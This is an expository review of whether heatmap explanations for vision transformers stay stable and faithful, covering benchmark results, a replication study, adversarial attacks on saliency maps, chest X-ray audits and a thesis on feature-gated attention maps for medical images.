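A hospital may compress an X-ray before storing it, and two scanners may produce slightly different pictures of the same chest. If a ViT's diagnosis stays the same but its heatmap moves from one lung to the other, a doctor has reason to doubt the heatmap. It therefore seems reasonable to require explanations to be stable, meaning that they change little when the image changes slightly. Stability is different from faithfulness, though, because a heatmap that marks the centre of every image is perfectly stable but contains no information about the model.

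### When should an explanation change?

A faithful explanation should change when the model's computation changes, and the prediction shows only part of that computation.

| | Explanation stays the same | Explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction stays the same | Expected if the model still uses the same evidence, but a constant map does this too | A warning sign, unless the model has switched to other evidence |
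| Prediction changes | Suspicious, unless the model was nearly undecided | Expected, but the new map may still be wrong |

A correct map can change abruptly, as in the example of the bird with water on both sides. Suppose the "waterbird" score is the larger of two numbers, 2.01 from the left side and 2.00 from the right. Slightly darkening the left side lowers its number to 1.99. The score falls by only 0.01, but the right side now determines it. A gradient map therefore moves entirely from left to right, although it shows the gradient correctly both before and after the change.

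A faithful map can also stay nearly the same when the prediction changes. If the model gives "waterbird" 51% and "landbird" 49%, a tiny alteration to the image can reverse the order while the model uses almost the same evidence. The map for "waterbird" should then hardly change.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) measured both properties for 11 methods on ImageNet photographs. The table gives the results for five of these methods on ViT-Base. Sensitivity is how much a map changes when the image changes slightly.

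| Method | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.152 | 0.493 | 0.150 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.289 | 0.390 | 0.068 |
| Plain gradients | 0.336 | 0.257 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.400 | 0.525 | 0.138 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.897 | 0.406 | 0.142 |

The most stable method was not the best on either removal test. Plain gradients were more stable than Grad-CAM but did worse on both tests. On ResNet-50, a method that covers one square of the image at a time had a sensitivity of exactly zero, yet its insertion score was the third lowest of the 11. A good stability score therefore doesn't show that a method will do well on removal tests, and the same limitation applies to PACE's stability score.

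### Faithful ViTs

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, made stability part of their definition of a faithful ViT. Let $f(x)$ be the attention vector for image $x$, with one number per patch, and let $\bar y(x)$ be the predicted probabilities. For every altered image $x'$ within distance $R$ of $x$, they require

$$\frac{|T_k(f(x))\cap T_k(f(x'))|}{k}\ge\beta\qquad\text{and}\qquad D(\bar y(x),\bar y(x'))\le\gamma,$$

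where $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring patches and $D$ measures the difference between two distributions. With $k=10$ and $\beta=0.8$, at least eight of the top ten patches must stay in the top ten.

A model that gives every image the same attention vector and the same prediction meets both conditions perfectly. Hu and colleagues say elsewhere that an explanation should change when someone heavily alters important features, but their definition doesn't require this.

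Their method adds random Gaussian noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones), and gives the result to an ordinary ViT. They repeat this with fresh noise to make the result more reliable. The noise makes two similar images hard to tell apart. If its standard deviation is $\sigma$, the Rényi divergence between the noisy versions, a measure of how distinguishable they are, is

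$$D_\alpha=\frac{\alpha\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\alpha>1$ is a setting of the measure. No later processing can increase this divergence, so the predictions stay within $\gamma$ of each other if $\sigma^2\ge\alpha R^2/(2\gamma)$. A similar condition, which depends on the gaps between attention scores, is meant to keep the top patches in place.

This argument doesn't depend on what comes after the noise. It would apply equally to an edge detector, so it can guarantee that an attention map is stable but not that it is faithful. The explanation also describes the ViT together with the noise and the denoiser. If a hospital runs the ViT without them, the explanations would describe a different system from the one it uses.

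The guaranteed distance is small too. The experiments used noise with a standard deviation of 8 brightness levels out of 255. For a model that gives its top class 99% and the runner-up 1%, the condition on predictions then allows a total distance $R$ of about 15 levels. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224 colour image, that is about 0.04 of a level each. The main experiments altered every number by up to 8 levels, about 200 times as much. The guarantee therefore does not cover their results, which are evidence of how the method performs in practice.

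### The replication

Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated two of the ImageNet experiments. In one, they made small changes designed to cause misclassification to the outlined photographs that Chefer and colleagues had used, then compared the heatmaps with the outlines. The table shows the overlap for ViT-Base, averaged over object and background, where 1 is a perfect match.

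| Heatmap under attack | Original study | Replication |
|---|---:|---:|
| Last-layer attention | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Attention rollout | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Gradients with relevance | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Gradients with relevance, plus denoising | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The main result held up. Without an attack, Kurek and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.62 for gradients with relevance. The attack reduced the overlap by 0.10, and denoising recovered 0.06 of that. In the other experiment, a removal test on 4,000 photographs, they found the same general pattern as the original study.

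But denoising didn't help every heatmap. Rollout gained 0.06 on ViT-Base but lost 0.01 on DeiT, and last-layer attention on DeiT fell from 0.44 to 0.38. Kurek and colleagues suggest that methods without gradients benefit less, though rollout's gain on ViT-Base doesn't fit that explanation.

They also noticed that the original results follow a pattern rarely seen in measured data. For each model and dataset, nearly every heatmap measure rises by exactly 0.02 from one existing method to the next, then by 0.03 with denoising. Almost all the scores for DeiT are exactly 0.01 above those for ViT, and almost all the scores for Swin are exactly 0.02 above. They couldn't find the cause, because Hu and colleagues told them that the public code was out of date but didn't supply the current version.

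Kurek and colleagues couldn't verify either of the two theorems they examined as stated. One can be fixed by making an inequality strict. The proof of the other uses the smallest change in attention that keeps enough top patches in place, which is zero. It should use the smallest change that leaves too few in place. In their corrected theorem, the final inequality is reversed, so even zero noise would satisfy it, although their derivation correctly requires the noise to be large enough.

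The replication team would call the result a robust ViT rather than a faithful one, and the overlap test supports them. If an attack makes the model stop using the object, a faithful map should move away from the object, but a map scores better on this test if it stays there. The team also disagrees that the method is efficient. Hu and colleagues reported 0.32 seconds per image for denoising, but in the replication the full procedure took about 8.5 seconds per image, compared with 0.8 without denoising.

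### Changing the explanation on purpose

Someone can also alter an image deliberately so that its explanation changes and its prediction doesn't. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, look for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\frac1k\sum_{i\in P}I(x')_i+\lambda L(x',\hat y),\qquad \max_i|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon .$$

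Here $P$ is the set of the $k$ pixels that scored highest in the original map, $I(x')_i$ is pixel $i$'s new score, and $L$ is a penalty for moving away from the original prediction $\hat y$. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the alteration too small to see. Repetto and colleagues also describe earlier attacks that made an explanation match any chosen map, and others that changed the prediction but left the explanation looking the same.

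Such attacks are possible because a function's slope can change greatly while its value hardly changes. The function $x+0.001\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, yet its slope is 2 at $x=0$ and 0 at $x\approx0.003$, so a tiny step removes the gradient. Someone who controls the model can add similar ripples to it, which changes its gradients but barely affects its outputs. A dishonest developer could therefore make a biased model's heatmaps look medically sensible without removing the bias. Checking the heatmaps' stability wouldn't reveal this if the developer had also made them stable.

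Some of the instability in explanations comes from the ViT's design. *DAVE* traces artefacts in pixel-level maps to patch embeddings and attention, and keeps only the parts of the gradient that are stable under small changes to the image. This should remove meaningless patterns, but it could also remove evidence that the model uses if it uses that evidence in an unstable way.

### Ten explanation methods on medical images

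Repetto and colleagues tested ten methods on skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. They used eight networks, four of them transformers, but applied only two of the methods, AttnLRP and LibraGrad, to the transformers. LibraGrad, developed by Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar, prunes and rescales the paths that carry gradients backwards through the network.

The attacks used 100 images per method and changed each pixel value by at most 2 levels out of 255. The tests with ordinary alterations (lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise) used the full test sets. The table shows the results for a standard ViT on skin photographs. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two maps, while regional agreement compares where their weight lies after slight blurring. Both scores are 1 for identical maps.

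| Alteration | ViT accuracy | AttnLRP: SSIM | AttnLRP: regional agreement | LibraGrad: SSIM | LibraGrad: regional agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack on the map | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Lower contrast | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| JPEG compression | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Speckle noise | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

AttnLRP resisted the attacks best, but LibraGrad weighted the same regions more consistently under ordinary alterations. Repetto and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on the kind of stability a user needs.

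The paper describes the attack as a worst case, but JPEG compression changed the AttnLRP maps more than the attack did. This may be because compression alters the image more, but the search may also have missed stronger attacks. AttnLRP's high scores therefore don't show that it is secure against attacks.

Some of the changes in the maps under compression and speckle noise may be justified, because a faithful map could change when the prediction does. Accuracy on the original skin photographs was 0.93, so the ViT must have changed its prediction for at least 13% of the compressed ones. Results limited to images whose predictions stayed the same would be more informative. Comparing maps of unrelated images would also help, because a similarity of 0.8 means little if any two maps score 0.7.

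SmoothGrad's stability ranking depends heavily on how stability is measured. It was the most stable method overall on the convolutional networks here, including ResNet-50, but *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* found it the least stable of 11 methods on ResNet-50.

### Sensible heatmaps for wrong diagnoses

Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, examined what heatmaps look like when a model is wrong. They tested three classifiers, of which only Swin-B is a transformer. They made 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities, and kept only the boxes that at least two of three radiologists agreed on.

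Even when the prediction was correct, an average of at most 15.3% of the maps' weight fell inside the boxes. When a model predicted the wrong abnormality, the maps' weight on the real abnormal regions exceeded a calculated chance level by 9.8% across the three models. These maps may be faithful, because a model can use the right region and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

Swin-B's maps also highlighted the relevant region in 51.4% of the cases where the model missed an abnormality, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. The model may not have been close to detecting these abnormalities, because the maps explain the finding it rated most likely, and the region may have counted towards a different diagnosis. The heart also takes up much of the centre of a chest X-ray, so a map can easily overlap with it.

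All the images came from one public dataset. The audit explained only the top-rated finding, so it excluded pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis, which are clinically important. Zain and colleagues therefore present the audit as a warning procedure to use before deployment and do not claim that the classifiers are ready for patients.

An older comparison, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), found that Grad-CAM fell furthest short of human performance when locating abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes. These may be the abnormalities doctors most want help finding.

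### Adding features to an attention map

In the TU Wien thesis *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Šula (2026) tried to improve Chefer and colleagues' method of multiplying attention by gradients. For each patch, Šula multiplies the strength of each sparse autoencoder feature by the gradient of the class score with respect to that feature, then adds up the products. The sum sets a gate, a factor that strengthens or weakens the patch in the attention map. For chest X-rays, the gates range from 1/50 to 50.

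As a control, Šula shuffled the features' vectors so that each strength was paired with the wrong feature. Pixel-flipping scores can be compared only within the same dataset.

| Images | Map | SaCo (higher is better) | Faithfulness Correlation (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chest X-rays | Original | 0.459 | 0.309 | 93.2 |
| | With gates | 0.507 | 0.442 | 83.1 |
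| | With shuffled gates | 0.434 | 0.319 | 96.7 |
| Endoscopy | Original | 0.504 | 0.479 | 94.5 |
| | With gates | 0.656 | 0.525 | 92.8 |
| | With shuffled gates | 0.567 | 0.480 | 95.4 |
| ImageNet | Original | 0.250 | 0.314 | 8.83 |
| | With gates | 0.337 | 0.358 | 8.52 |
| | With shuffled gates | 0.242 | 0.250 | 9.70 |

The gated maps did best on every measure, and all the improvements over the original maps were statistically significant except for pixel flipping on endoscopy images. The evidence is strongest for chest X-rays, where pixel flipping improved by 10.8%. This test uses only the order of the patches, so the gates must have improved the ranking. Some of the gain in SaCo may come only from higher contrast. On endoscopy images, shuffled gates also raised SaCo, from 0.504 to 0.567, but made pixel flipping results slightly worse.

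Šula attributes the improvement to the meaning of the features, but the algebra suggests a simpler explanation. *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* (2026), the workshop version, shows that the patch score is

$$\sum_k(D^{\top}g)_k f_k=g^{\top}Df=g^{\top}\hat x,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the feature vectors, $g$ is the gradient for the patch's embedding, and $\hat x$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of that embedding. The individual features drop out of the sum. If the reconstruction is good, almost the same score is available without an autoencoder, by multiplying the gradient by the original embedding.

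The shuffled control can't rule this out because shuffling replaces the embedding with a different vector, although Šula says it preserves the quality of the reconstruction. Suppose the feature vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the strengths are 3 and 1, and the gradient is $(2,-1)$. The reconstruction is $(3,1)$ and the score is 5. Swapping the vectors changes the reconstruction to $(1,3)$ and the score to −1. The thesis therefore shows that gradient times embedding is useful for adjusting the map, but not that the autoencoder's features are necessary.

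### Do heatmaps help doctors catch errors?

The chest X-ray audit most clearly shows why clinicians should be cautious with heatmaps. A heatmap can highlight a real abnormality even when the model names the wrong disease, so this overlap doesn't confirm the diagnosis. If the heatmap highlights a different area, that is a reason to look more closely, but either the model or the heatmap could be wrong.

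The Genoa results suggest rerunning the model on a slightly compressed copy of the image before using a map to choose a biopsy site. If the diagnosis stays the same but the highlighted region moves, the location is too uncertain to guide the needle. The region could still be wrong even if it doesn't move.

Scores such as SaCo don't measure whether heatmaps help doctors notice a model's mistakes. Šula cites research in which multimodal explanations significantly improved physicians' ability to detect model failures and biases. Those explanations combine several kinds of information, so the result doesn't show how much a heatmap contributes by itself. Šula's own maps haven't been tested this way, and the thesis leaves open whether doctors would find them more useful.

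A suitable trial would show doctors the same cases with the model's prediction alone, the prediction and its real heatmap, or the prediction and a convincing fake heatmap made without the model. It would mainly measure how often doctors accept a wrong diagnosis. If the real and fake heatmaps had the same effect, any benefit would not depend on faithfulness. If both made doctors accept more errors than the prediction alone did, showing even a faithful heatmap would be harmful.
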